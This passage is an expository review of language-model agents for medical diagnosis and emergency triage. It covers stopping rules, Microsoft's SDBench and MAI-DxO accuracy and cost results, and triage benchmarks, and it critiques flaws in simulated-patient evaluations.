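The agent stops when no question has a positive net value. For the chest-pain patient from the previous section, a missed coronary case counts as 10 units of harm and a needless referral as 1. Question 2, whether the pain spreads to the arm or jaw, lowers the expected harm from 0.80 to 0.44, so it is worth asking if the burden of asking is less than 0.36 units.

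If he says yes to Question 2, the probability of acute coronary syndrome rises to 80%, and the agent refers him. Question 1, whether the pain burns after meals, then has no value, because even a yes would lower the probability only to 39%, still far above the 9% at which referral becomes the better choice. If he says no to Question 2, the probability falls to 5%, and Question 1 is worth 0.11 units because a no to it would raise the probability to about 12% and change the decision. If each question carries a penalty of 0.05 units, the agent should stop after a yes to Question 2 and continue after a no. A 95% confidence threshold would make it continue in both cases. The rule of Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, which stops only when no remaining test is expected to shift the agent's belief much, might do the same.

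Dong and colleagues compared their rule with fixed budgets and hand-tuned confidence thresholds on four tasks: guessing animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, choosing flights and shopping online. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. They describe it as parameter-free, but someone still has to decide how much harm a wrong diagnosis does and how much burden a question adds. Unlike CaRDI's rule, it also looks only one question ahead, so it can stop too soon when two answers together would change the decision but neither would alone.

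Developers can also train a model to recognise when it has enough information. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used simulated interviews in which one answer had sharply raised the chance of a correct diagnosis, and labelled that point "stop". It paired each interview with a copy labelled "continue", in which the last question and answer were replaced with less useful ones. Before training, the small model rarely chose to stop, however much information it had gathered. Ordinary training taught it to stop when the conversation was long, whereas the paired examples taught it to stop when the decisive answer arrived. The trained model's advantage over asking a fixed number of questions shrank on skin cases, which were not in the training data.

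Wu and Rus (2026), in *Safe to Stop?*, add the option of passing the case to a clinician. They used records of 1,834 emergency visits for abdominal pain and a separate model to estimate the risk that the agent's current diagnosis was wrong. When the agent decided for itself when to stop, it diagnosed every patient and was wrong in 30.8% of cases. With a rule based on these risk estimates, it diagnosed 78.8% of patients and was wrong in 16.9% of those. Per 100 patients, the rule reduced wrong diagnoses from 31 to 13 and correct ones from 69 to 65, and left 21 patients for a clinician. This is a good tradeoff if a clinician is available. However, Wu and Rus had seen the test labels during earlier development and call the results exploratory. The rule also met both its error and coverage targets in only 6 of 20 repeat splits of the development data.

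The agent's own stopping score barely distinguished right diagnoses from wrong ones. By that score, a wrong diagnosis looked riskier than a right one 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. By the separate model's estimate, it did so 85% of the time. The agent was also wrong more often after the full set of tests (34.3% of cases) than from the history alone (28.3%).

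## Agents that also order tests

For many diseases, a doctor needs a blood test, a scan or a biopsy to confirm what the patient's answers suggest. An agent that can order tests must choose among them much as it chooses among questions, but a brain scan costs far more than a question and a biopsy can harm the patient.

Microsoft has run the best-known experiments on agents that also order tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called SDBench and an agent called MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator). On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a paper on the same system that added newer models, a second set of more typical cases, and physicians who could look things up.

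### How the benchmark works

SDBench uses 304 consecutive teaching cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a tumour. The agent starts with a summary of two or three sentences. One summary describes a 52-year-old man with fever and respiratory failure, and says that imaging showed opacities in his lungs and that red cells made up 56.9% of his blood. This is more information than most patients would give in their opening complaint.

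At each turn, the agent can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. The gatekeeper, OpenAI's o4-mini, has the full published article, including the final diagnosis. Under rules that physicians devised, it reveals a finding only when the agent asks for it, doesn't interpret results, and refuses vague requests, so the agent must order a "CBC" (a complete blood count), not "blood work". If a single finding would settle the diagnosis, the gatekeeper reveals it only when the agent orders the exact test for it.

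A published case contains only the tests that the original doctors did. In early trials of SDBench, the gatekeeper answered "Not Available" to requests for any other test, as the one used by Ravenda and colleagues does. Nori and colleagues found that the agent could take this reply as a sign that it was on the wrong track, which discouraged other reasonable lines of enquiry. The SDBench gatekeeper therefore makes up a result that fits the rest of the case, without telling the agent. Li, Li and Li (2026) also note, in *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations*, that the information a simulator returns affects when a model stops.

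Another OpenAI model, o3, grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning the core disease is right and treatment would stay largely the same. Microsoft's own physicians checked 112 of these grades and disagreed with five, four of which they thought were too strict.

SDBench also estimates what each diagnosis would cost. A visit to a physician costs $300 and covers any number of questions and examination findings until the agent orders a test. A language model translates each test into standard US billing codes, and the prices come from a large US health system's 2023 price list. The estimates are rough, but they are calculated the same way for every agent and physician. They leave out pain, risk and waiting time.

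### Five roles played by one model

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors:

- **Dr. Hypothesis** keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, with probabilities, and revises it after each finding.
- **Dr. Test-Chooser** picks up to three tests per round that should best separate those diseases.
- **Dr. Challenger** looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it.
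- **Dr. Stewardship** suggests cheaper tests that would give the same information, and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to reveal much.
- **Dr. Checklist** checks that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The panel then agrees to ask questions, order tests or, if it is certain enough, give a diagnosis. Test-Chooser has the same aim as the information-gain formulas, but the preprint does not describe calculating information gain separately, so the choice of tests depends on how well the model follows its instruction. Challenger is meant to prevent the problem Sanghvi and colleagues saw, in which agreement among several simulated physicians made their agent overconfident.

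Nori and colleagues published a transcript of one case, a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. After three rounds of five questions each, the panel ranked IgG4-related disease first. This is an immune disorder that causes swelling and scarring in organs. Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues, was second, and lymphoma was third. Test-Chooser ordered an IgG4 blood test and some cheap general blood tests. Challenger pointed out that signs of disease in the bones would favour Erdheim-Chester, but agreed that the IgG4 test was quicker and cheaper. The IgG4 level was normal, so the panel moved Erdheim-Chester to first and IgG4-related disease to third. It then ordered a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a genetic test.

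### Accuracy and cost in 2025

For comparison, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The physicians typed questions and test orders to the same gatekeeper, and were not allowed to use search engines, language models or other online sources. They worked only on the 56 most recent cases, which the researchers had kept hidden while developing MAI-DxO. On average, they spent 11.8 minutes, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests per case.

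| Who made the diagnosis | Cases | Accuracy | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, no references | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 304 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI agents tended to do better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the physicians' low score. The best physician reached 41%. The physicians also asked for one thing at a time, while the agents could send several questions or tests together. When MAI-DxO had to make one request at a time on the 56 cases, its accuracy stayed at 83.9% and its cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991.

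Microsoft announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) that MAI-DxO was right in up to 85% of cases, more than four times as often as the physicians, and was also more cost-effective. The combined panels reached the 85% figure, but they spent more than twice as much per case as the physicians. The version that spent less than the physicians was right in about 80% of cases. The cost-effectiveness claim holds if cost means dollars per correct diagnosis, which was about $8,400 for the combined panels and $14,900 for the physicians.

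### Accuracy and cost in 2026

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the *Science* results. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the hard journal cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that the emergency cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of emergency department visits.

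EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also reports that physicians working without references scored 22% on the hard cases.

| | 2025 preprint | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, headline result | 85.5% | 83% |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper version | 79.9% | 81% |
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | 22% |
| Physicians with references | Not tested | 36% |

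Physicians without references did about as well in 2026 as in 2025, so access to textbooks and online references probably explains most of the rise to 36%. It probably also explains most of the change in the claim about the system's accuracy, from "four times" that of physicians to more than twice in Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The 2025 comparison exaggerated the system's advantage over a doctor who can look things up, but a 47-point gap is still very large.

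MAI-DxO's own score hardly changed from 2025 to 2026, even though the best results came from o3 in 2025 and from the newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 in 2026. Unless the scoring became stricter, the system may be close to the highest score possible with this gatekeeper and judge.

Reports differ on how much the 2026 system saved. EconoTimes writes that the cheaper version cost less than half as much as comparison systems, and IT之家 reports that the system cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians. Both figures are for simulated test orders, and no hospital has yet achieved these savings.

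### What the panel adds to the model

In the 2025 results, o3 with the panel and no budget limit was 3.3 points more accurate than o3 alone, a difference of about ten cases out of 304 that was not statistically significant. The panel also cut the cost by 40%. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average gain across models from several companies was 11 points. So with the strongest model available at the time, the panel's clearest benefit was ordering fewer or cheaper tests.

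Combining several panels raised o3's accuracy by 6.9 points, a significant gain. But the comparison was with a single run of o3, so some of the gain may come from making several attempts and choosing the best answer, which o3 could also do without a panel.

Even the cost saving may have little to do with the five roles. The models working alone got a short prompt that didn't mention cost and told them to "ask for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis". The panel's instructions were to prefer cheap tests and order no more than three per round. Simply telling o3 to keep costs down might have achieved much of the saving. To find out what the roles contribute, researchers would have to give the model working alone the same advice about costs and evidence, without asking it to play five doctors.

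One case shows how the panel can help. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and gave a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. With the panel, it considered toxins the patient could have found in the hospital, asked about hand sanitizer, and confirmed the answer with a blood test, for a total of $795.

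*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 字母榜, retells a case from the *Science* paper. The patient had fallen repeatedly, had weak legs, bruised easily, and was losing teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on the nerves, ordered a series of tests, and missed the cause. The panel connected the patient's bleeding gums with an earlier gastric bypass operation and a diet with little fruit, and a vitamin C test confirmed scurvy. The researchers chose this case as an example, so it illustrates the panel's method but can't show how often the panel finds a diagnosis that GPT-5 alone misses.

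In 2026 the model again seems to have mattered more than the panel. IT之家 reports that, in the study's own data, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with the panel adding to it. In the commentary *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, the physician Yesil (2026) likewise concludes that the underlying models "still do the heavy lifting". *DxO* (2026), a report on the French technology site Begeek, says the panel brought only limited gains on emergency cases. The 80% score on those cases is therefore mostly evidence about the models.

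### Questions or test results

A reader who wants to know whether questioning helps needs to separate the patient's answers from the test results. Nori and colleagues set up the right comparison. One version of MAI-DxO, "Instant Answer", diagnoses from the opening summary alone. Another, "Question Only", can ask about history and examination findings but can't order tests. With the same model in every version, the contributions would be:

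gain from questions = Question Only − Instant Answer

further gain from tests = full panel − Question Only

The preprint shows these versions on a graph, but its main text doesn't give the accuracy of either, so the 81.9% can't be divided precisely. Nori and colleagues also didn't test the models on the complete cases, so a recovered share can't be calculated.

Even with exact figures, some of the apparent gain from questions would come from test results rather than from what a patient can say, as in the MedClarify experiments. In the case of the 63-year-old woman, the agent asked whether she had had any scans in the past few months. The gatekeeper replied with detailed reports of two CT scans and an MRI, including the thickened tissue around her kidneys and aorta. The agent had not yet ordered a test, so under the pricing rules these reports were part of a $300 visit.

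There is some indirect evidence on whether ordering tests helps. Models working alone that ordered few tests scored between 30% and 50%, while those that tested extensively, at $4,000 to $7,900 per case, scored 70% to 79%. Nori and colleagues take this as a sign that gathering information remains crucial even for the most advanced models. However, the stronger models also ordered more tests, and they might have scored higher even with the same information. Comparing versions of MAI-DxO that use the same model avoids this problem. Without a budget limit, MAI-DxO spent almost twice as much as with one but was only two percentage points more accurate. The first $2,400 or so of visits and tests seems to have provided most of the useful information, though this comparison doesn't show how accurate the agent would have been with no tests.

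### Objections and the researchers' replies

The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, a report on the 2025 results, asks whether the system is good at diagnosing rare diseases but not common ones. Nori and colleagues accept this limitation. None of their patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a serious disease in someone who didn't have one. An agent that tends to diagnose rare diseases will do well on teaching cases but might order many needless biopsies in an ordinary clinic.

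The emergency cases in the *Science* paper partly answer this. MAI-DxO still led on more typical patients, but its lead shrank from 47 points to 33. Overall accuracy doesn't measure false alarms, however, and someone deciding whether to use the system would need to know how often it orders invasive tests for patients with harmless conditions.

The choice of physicians is harder to defend. A primary care doctor who suspected an unusual cancer would refer the patient to a specialist and would not normally manage the later tests. Nori and colleagues chose generalists because the cases span more specialties than any one doctor can master. They call the comparison a first approximation and ask whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or with a whole hospital team. The comparison is still relevant to a doctor working alone in a remote area. The 2026 study let physicians use references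 but again left out specialists and teams, so neither study shows that MAI-DxO would do better than the hospitals that normally treat such patients.

Some of the cases could also have been in the models' training data. In 2025, the researchers checked for this with the set of 56 recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did as well on these as on the older ones, which is good evidence that it had not simply memorised the answers. These cases are a weaker check for models from 2026, whose training data may include them.

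The most serious weakness is that the gatekeeper, which has access to the diagnosis, invents findings. In the published transcript, Nori and colleagues mark which replies came from the article and which the gatekeeper made up, but the agent couldn't see these marks. The gatekeeper made up nine of the 15 answers to questions about the 63-year-old woman. It also made up the normal IgG4 level that moved Erdheim-Chester disease to first place, and the biopsy and X-ray results that then closely matched that disease.

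Nori and colleagues argue that inventing results is less misleading than replying "Not Available". They also asked physicians to review 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, which included both real and invented results. The reviewers flagged eight as possibly problematic, and after discussion judged that none gave away the diagnosis. This suggests that obvious hints are rare, but an invented result can look proper and still be clearer than the real one would have been. Real biopsies can miss the diseased tissue, and real results can fit two diseases equally well. The physicians compared with the AI received invented results from the same gatekeeper, so the problem doesn't favour only the AI, but anyone who orders the right confirmatory test is likely to get an unusually clear answer.

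### The planned hospital study

Microsoft plans a prospective study (one that enrols patients and then collects their data) with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to EconoTimes, patients will interact with MAI-DxO themselves, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. Microsoft has not given a start date.

The patients will answer from memory and in their own words, without a gatekeeper that knows the diagnosis. The records in MIMIC-IV-ED also come from Beth Israel Deaconess, so the study won't show how the system performs on a very different population. The physicians' evaluations will sometimes be wrong too, so where they disagree with MAI-DxO, the researchers will need later test results or follow-up to tell which was right.

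## Questioning for triage

MAI-DxO had to name a disease and could keep asking questions and ordering tests until it was ready. A triage nurse in an emergency department has only a short interview to decide who needs a doctor now and who can wait. An answer is useful only if it could change that decision. Telling acid reflux from a strained muscle can remove up to one bit of entropy, but it makes little difference to how soon the patient needs a doctor. Asking someone with a minor head injury about blood thinners can matter a great deal, because those drugs make bleeding inside the skull more likely.

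Many emergency departments use the five-level Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which sorts patients by how urgent their case is and which hospital resources they will probably need, such as blood tests, scans or a drip. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026) describes the levels as follows.

| ESI level | Patient |
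|---|---|
| 1 | Needs immediate life-saving treatment |
| 2 | High-risk situation or severe distress |
| 3 | Stable, but needs two or more resources |
| 4 | Stable, needs one resource |
| 5 | Stable, needs no resources |

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* points out that when a chatbot advises the public directly, under-triage can delay or prevent life-saving treatment, whereas over-triage mainly uses up medical resources.

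*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, 2026) tested an interviewing agent from Verily against limits set in advance to reflect this inequality. The agent had to under-triage fewer than 5% of urgent cases and fewer than 15% of non-urgent ones, but could over-triage up to 30%. On 772 simulated cases, it under-triaged 6.9% of urgent cases and 18.4% of non-urgent ones, and its over-triage rate was 11.0%. It failed both under-triage limits but stayed far below the over-triage limit, which suggests that it should have sent more patients to urgent care.

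### What the nurse sees and what the patient must be asked

Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, built a test of triage interviews called EHR2Dial-Triage from 4,041 emergency department visits in the MIMIC-IV-ED database. One language model plays the nurse and another plays the patient. The researchers divided each visit's record into three parts:

- **What the nurse sees at the start:** age, sex, the first vital signs and diagnoses from earlier visits.
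- **What the patient can report:** the main complaint, a pain score, how they arrived, their medicines and their past illnesses.
- **What neither model sees:** the ESI level that the real nurse recorded, later measurements, drugs given in the department and the final diagnosis.

A verifier checks every clinical statement against the record, then logs which entry supports it, who said it first and in which round. In one example, the patient mentions nausea and abdominal discomfort in round 1. In round 2, the nurse model reads out a heart rate of 102 and the patient rates the pain at 6 out of 10. High blood pressure and diabetes come up in round 3, and three medicines come up in round 4. The nurse model gets no credit for the heart rate, which it already had, or for facts that the patient repeats.

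The patient has to report the main complaint during the interview, so the interview starts with less information than the opening-complaint condition. Any improvement measured from the start therefore includes the benefit of learning why the patient came.

### How far the answers narrowed the urgency level

Zhu and colleagues used a fixed classifier, a simple statistical model trained on other patients, to predict the recorded ESI level after each round. Its inputs were the nurse's starting information and whatever the patient had revealed so far. By round 10 it was right in 59% of cases, compared with 42% for always guessing level 3, the most common level. But the interview probably added less than 17 percentage points, because a classifier given only the vital signs and past diagnoses might already have beaten 42%.

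The classifier's average entropy (how widely it spread probability over the five levels) fell from 1.61 to 1.04 nats. The starting value needs checking, because 1.61 is the natural logarithm of 5, the entropy when all five levels are equally likely. In this set of visits, level 3 makes up 42% and level 5 only 0.3%. A prediction based only on the proportions of each level would have an entropy of about 1.27 nats, and adding vital signs should lower that further.

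The paper describes the classifier as always having the nurse's starting information, which is hard to reconcile with a starting value of 1.61 nats. The first point on the graph may have been measured before the classifier saw any information, or its training may have treated the levels as equally common. In the first case, some of the fall is unrelated to the questions. Measured from 1.27 nats, the fall would be 0.23 instead of 0.57.

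A separate experiment avoids this problem by comparing later rounds. Eleven models each played the nurse with the same simulated patients. The classifier's entropy was between 1.02 and 1.12 nats after round 2 and between 0.69 and 0.76 after round 10, a fall of 0.27 to 0.41 nats. The patient had probably stated the complaint by round 2, so this fall is better evidence that further questions helped. The round-10 values are well below the 1.04 nats in the first analysis, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. As with diagnosis, lower entropy doesn't show that the classifier was getting closer to the right answer.

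### Good interviewers and good raters

The eleven models obtained almost the same number of facts for most of the interview. After round 2 they had 18.9% to 19.8% of what the patient could report, and after round 6 they had 52.7% to 53.9%. By round 6, MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small medical model, had obtained about as much as Claude Fable 5. The models diverged only after that, and by round 10 they had between 58.1% and 68.0%.

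Zhu and colleagues suggest that most models recognise the same obvious questions but differ in whether they find further topics afterwards. The models that did best later in the questioning tended to combine specific questions about symptoms with open-ended ones. But the early scores might also have been close because the simulated patient followed the same disclosure rules with every model.

The mix of facts in the records also limits what these percentages mean. The average record contains about seven facts about medicines, but only one or two about the complaint, one about pain and one about how the patient arrived. Medicines therefore make up more than half of what a model can elicit, and a model could score highly by working through a medicine list that has no bearing on urgency. Coverage of medicines and past illnesses ranged from 43.1% to 56.5% by round 10, which probably explains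 most of the late divergence. The listed sources contain no separate account of when the symptoms began or how they changed, although a triage nurse would ask about both.

In a second test, every model read the same completed interview and rated the patient's urgency. The table shows six of the eleven models. Weighted kappa measures agreement with the recorded urgency level, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Errors are weighted by the square of their size, so a rating two levels out counts four times as much as a rating one level out.

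| Model | Facts elicited by round 10 | Weighted kappa | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 68.0% | 0.05 | 62.1% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 67.7% | 0.12 | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 66.1% | 0.40 | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.1% | 0.30 | 33.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.9% | 0.52 | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 58.1% | 0.41 | 46.0% |

GLM-4.7-Flash elicited the most facts, but its urgency ratings agreed with the recorded levels hardly better than chance. Claude Fable 5 was the best rater but ranked sixth at eliciting facts. It might therefore make sense to have one model ask the questions and another rate the urgency, although Zhu and colleagues did not test such a pair.

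The under-triage rates are high, but they are hard to interpret alone. A model could reduce its under-triage to zero by putting every patient in level 1. MedGemma never used levels 4 or 5, which must have lowered its rate. The researchers also chose a sample with more very sick patients than usual. Level 1 makes up 16.7% of the sampled visits, compared with 5.7% of the whole database, so the rates don't predict what would happen in an ordinary emergency department.

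Confidence was a poor warning of the worst errors, which Zhu and colleagues define as giving level 4 or 5 to a patient recorded as level 1 or 2. Most models with enough such errors to compare were at least about as confident in them as in their correct ratings, though GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), each chatbot received all the relevant facts in one message. The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time. A rule that ends the interview once the model is confident would not have caught those errors.

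### Whether the recorded level is right

Accuracy in EHR2Dial-Triage means agreement with the level that a nurse recorded, and nurses make mistakes. Sax and colleagues (2023), whom Zhu and colleagues cite, examined more than five million emergency visits and classed 32.2% of the ratings as wrong. Only 3.3% of all visits were under-triaged, so the great majority of errors were over-triage. If the same error rate held in the EHR2Dial-Triage visits, a model that always gave the correct level would agree with the record only about 68% of the time. The classifier's 59% would then be only about nine points below that, but some of its agreement would come from repeating the nurses' mistakes.

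Nurses also see things that a transcript lacks, such as how a patient walks or whether they look grey. When a model's answer differs from the record, the nurse may have seen something that nobody mentioned.

Asking several doctors gives a better standard, but they often disagree too. In the test by Patwardhan, up to five doctors rated each case without seeing the agent's advice, and the most common rating counted as correct. The doctors were unanimous in 409 of 770 cases. The agent under-triaged 1.0% of the urgent cases on which they were unanimous, compared with 6.9% of all urgent cases. Many of its apparent errors were therefore in cases where the doctors disagreed, although those may be the cases in which a further question would be most useful.

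### Real triage conversations

*Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used 1,057 recorded conversations between nurses and real patients at three South Korean hospitals. The models read the conversations and rated the urgency, but asked no questions themselves. In one conversation, a patient reports blood in the stool, and the nurse asks when it started, whether the whole toilet was red, what medicines the patient takes, and whether they feel dizzy or breathless. A model reading this benefits from the nurse's choice of questions, so the study tests only how well models use the answers.

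The Korean scale also has five levels, but the recordings cover only levels 3 to 5, because asking the sickest patients for consent could have delayed their treatment. Lee and colleagues counted level 3 as urgent and levels 4 and 5 as not urgent. Without example conversations in the prompt, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right in 73.8% of cases. Calling every patient urgent would have been right almost as often, because 72.0% of them were. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

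| Rater | Accuracy | Urgent patients missed (of 761) | Non-urgent patients rated urgent (of 296) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.8% | 244 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 69 | 227 |
| Calling everyone urgent | 72.0% | 0 | 296 |

Flash has the highest accuracy, but it also misses by far the largest number of urgent patients. If missing an urgent patient is even 1.2 times as bad as rating a non-urgent one too high, rating everyone urgent does better than both models. That policy would be useless in practice, because staff couldn't tell whom to see first. But it shows why accuracy alone is a bad measure of triage, and why Patwardhan set separate limits for each kind of error.

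Emergency physicians also independently re-rated 50 of the cases. They disagreed with the nurse on four, and in all four they thought the nurse had rated the patient's urgency too low. Four cases are too few to estimate how often nurses underrate urgency, but they are a reason not to count every higher rating by a model as over-triage.

### Urgency ratings with and without the agent's questions

Most studies of triage agents have no opening-complaint condition, so they can't show whether the agent's questions improved its urgency ratings.

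*AI Agents for Conversational Patient Triage* (Rashidian, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier Verily agent in 519 simulated interviews, and the agent asked questions in all of them. Its urgency ratings agreed with those of each of two doctors (kappa 0.79 and 0.74) slightly more than the doctors' ratings agreed with each other (0.72). But the doctors could see the agent's rating when they gave their own and had to explain in writing if they chose a different one, which probably pushed them towards agreeing with it. Patwardhan's later test fixed this by hiding the agent's output, but every case again included an interview.

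In *TriageSim*, Srirag, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) generated 814 conversations in which a nurse agent could question the patient and request vital signs. The agent logged a provisional urgency level at every turn. Comparing its early and final levels with the correct ones could show whether the interview helped, but the researchers used the conversations for a different test. They had other models read the finished transcripts and rate the urgency, with average weighted kappas of only 0.26 on the ESI and 0.33 on the Australasian scale. Transcripts made by speech recognition gave almost the same results as the original text, and Srirag and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is clinical reasoning, not speech recognition errors.

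Albalawi and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's ratings of 1,000 patients with and without a nurse–patient dialogue. The model rated 41.8% of patients correctly from the complaint, vital signs and other basic data alone. Adding the dialogue raised accuracy to 71.1% overall, and from 9.5% to 93.0% for level 1 patients.

However, GPT-5.2 asked none of the questions. GPT-4.1 had written each dialogue from the patient's record, including the correct ESI level, with instructions to make the patient's behavior match that level. Level 1 patients might be barely responsive, while level 5 patients mainly wanted reassurance. When the researchers checked 50 dialogues against the records, they found no new clinical facts, only existing ones repeated or reworded. The extra 29 points therefore most likely come from clues to the correct level that GPT-4.1 wrote into the dialogues. Two emergency nurses who read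 the same dialogues showed high agreement, but they could have picked up the same clues.

*Collaborative Medical Triage under Uncertainty* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies a different kind of triage, choosing the right hospital department. An agent questioned simulated patients built from 3,360 Chinese medical records. Its accuracy rose from 66.5% in the first round, when the patient stated only the main complaint, to 74.2% in the fourth. This is moderate evidence that a few questions help direct patients to the right specialist. It is only weak evidence on whether questions help judge urgency, because a heart attack and a routine heart check-up can belong to the same department. Cheng and colleagues also tested which parts of the system mattered, but they used only the 258 cases that the full system had first got wrong and then corrected. Because of this selection, the full system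 scored 100% on these cases, which makes any reduced version look worse.

*BayesBench* (2026) comes closest to testing how a model's own questions affect its judgment of urgency. It compares active engagement, where the model asks questions, with passive engagement in 100 triage cases, and measures the final probability the model assigns to the correct urgency level. For LLaMA 3B, that probability was 0.054 lower with active engagement, with a standard error of 0.013. The difference is too large to be chance, but LLaMA 3B is a very small model and stronger ones may do better. The passive model also seems to have been given symptoms as the conversation went on. If so, the result doesn't show whether asking questions is better than judging from the initial complaint alone.

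The models in *BayesBench* responded sensibly to individual symptoms, raising the urgency more for alarming ones than for neutral or reassuring ones. They erred mainly in combining the symptoms with how the patient talked and in converting the result into a level on the scale.

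## False gains from simulated patients

Most experiments so far have used a language model as the patient, and faults in that model can raise an agent's score even when the agent asks no better questions. The gain from questioning is the agent's score after the interview minus its score from the opening complaint alone, so a fault inflates the gain only if it raises the interview score more than the opening-complaint score.

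Sanghvi and colleagues list four leaks in earlier experiments:

- The doctor agent receives part of the case at the start, such as its first sentence.
- The agent chooses from a list of possible answers.
- The patient model uses the correct diagnosis to make up details that the case lacks.
- The experimenters convert the case into structured fields, some of which give the diagnosis away.

They write that these choices can inflate accuracy but didn't measure by how much. Supplying the first sentence should not inflate the gain if the agent gets the same sentence in the opening-complaint condition. The other leaks and several faults not on the list need a closer look.

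### A patient model that knows the diagnosis

Suppose the patient model's instructions include the word "pericarditis". When the agent asks "Anything else?", the model draws on textbook descriptions of the disease and adds that leaning forward eases the pain, a detail the original case may never have mentioned. The agent gets an excellent clue from a question that took no skill, and it could not have gotten that clue in the opening-complaint condition.

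In a triage experiment by Albalawi and colleagues, dialogues written by a model that knew the correct urgency level raised accuracy by 29 points. This is the closest thing to a measurement of how much a simulated patient's knowledge of the answer inflates accuracy. The same effect is plausible in diagnostic interviews but has not been measured. An experimenter could measure it by running the same interviews with and without the diagnosis in the patient's instructions.

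To hide the diagnosis, Sanghvi and colleagues deleted explicit mentions of it from their case descriptions and checked by hand that this removed no clinical evidence. A capable patient model can still work out many diseases from the symptoms it is told to report. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) therefore also forbids its patient model to use the disease's name or any synonym, and a separate step checks for leaks.

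*Think Like a Doctor* (Won, Kook and Jo, 2026) had two physicians review ten complete dialogues with simulated patients. The physicians noticed that some patients offered their own explanation, for example that a symptom seemed related to an earlier clot. The researchers had deliberately let articulate patients diagnose themselves, as real patients do. But a language model's guess about the case it is playing is probably right more often than a real patient's guess about their own.

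### Answer options

In the tests by Johri and colleagues, answer options made models look much better at diagnosis, but there was little sign that they exaggerated the gain from questioning. For GPT-4, questioning added 10.7 points to accuracy with options and 13.1 without. GPT-3.5 and Mistral also gained more without options, and only LLaMA-2 gained less.

An agent that sees the options before the interview could ask only about what separates the four diseases, which could change the result. An experimenter could test this by showing the options at the start in one run and only at the end in another. The MINT experiments compared these two orders, but only with models that asked no questions.

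### Clear and truthful replies

Clinicians have complained about overly helpful simulated patients since at least 2023. In *LLM-empowered Chatbots for Psychiatrist and Patient Simulation* (2023), psychiatrists found a patient chatbot too calm, polite and cooperative, with language close to the official diagnostic criteria. The chatbot followed instructions to behave more naturally for only the first few rounds unless the researchers added reminders during the conversation. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) describes much the same problem, with replies that are too uniform, formal and emotionally flat.

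Experimenters often deliberately choose easy patients. One of the simulators in the *MoBayes* tests can simulate patients with poor recall, confusion or limited language, but the main experiments used its cooperative "plain" patient, and the difficult ones appear only in an appendix.

Mansouri and colleagues measured how much this cooperation helps the models. They built 300 simulated patients from DDXPlus and MIMIC-IV-ED, and had seven models interview versions of them with and without communication problems. The six kinds of problem were poor memory, limited health knowledge, strong emotion, rambling, reluctance to disclose embarrassing facts, and fixed beliefs about the illness. Each difficult patient had two of these, at mild to fairly severe levels. For example, asked when the chest pain began, the easy patient says exactly three days ago, on Tuesday morning around eight, while the difficult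 one says maybe last week, or the week before.

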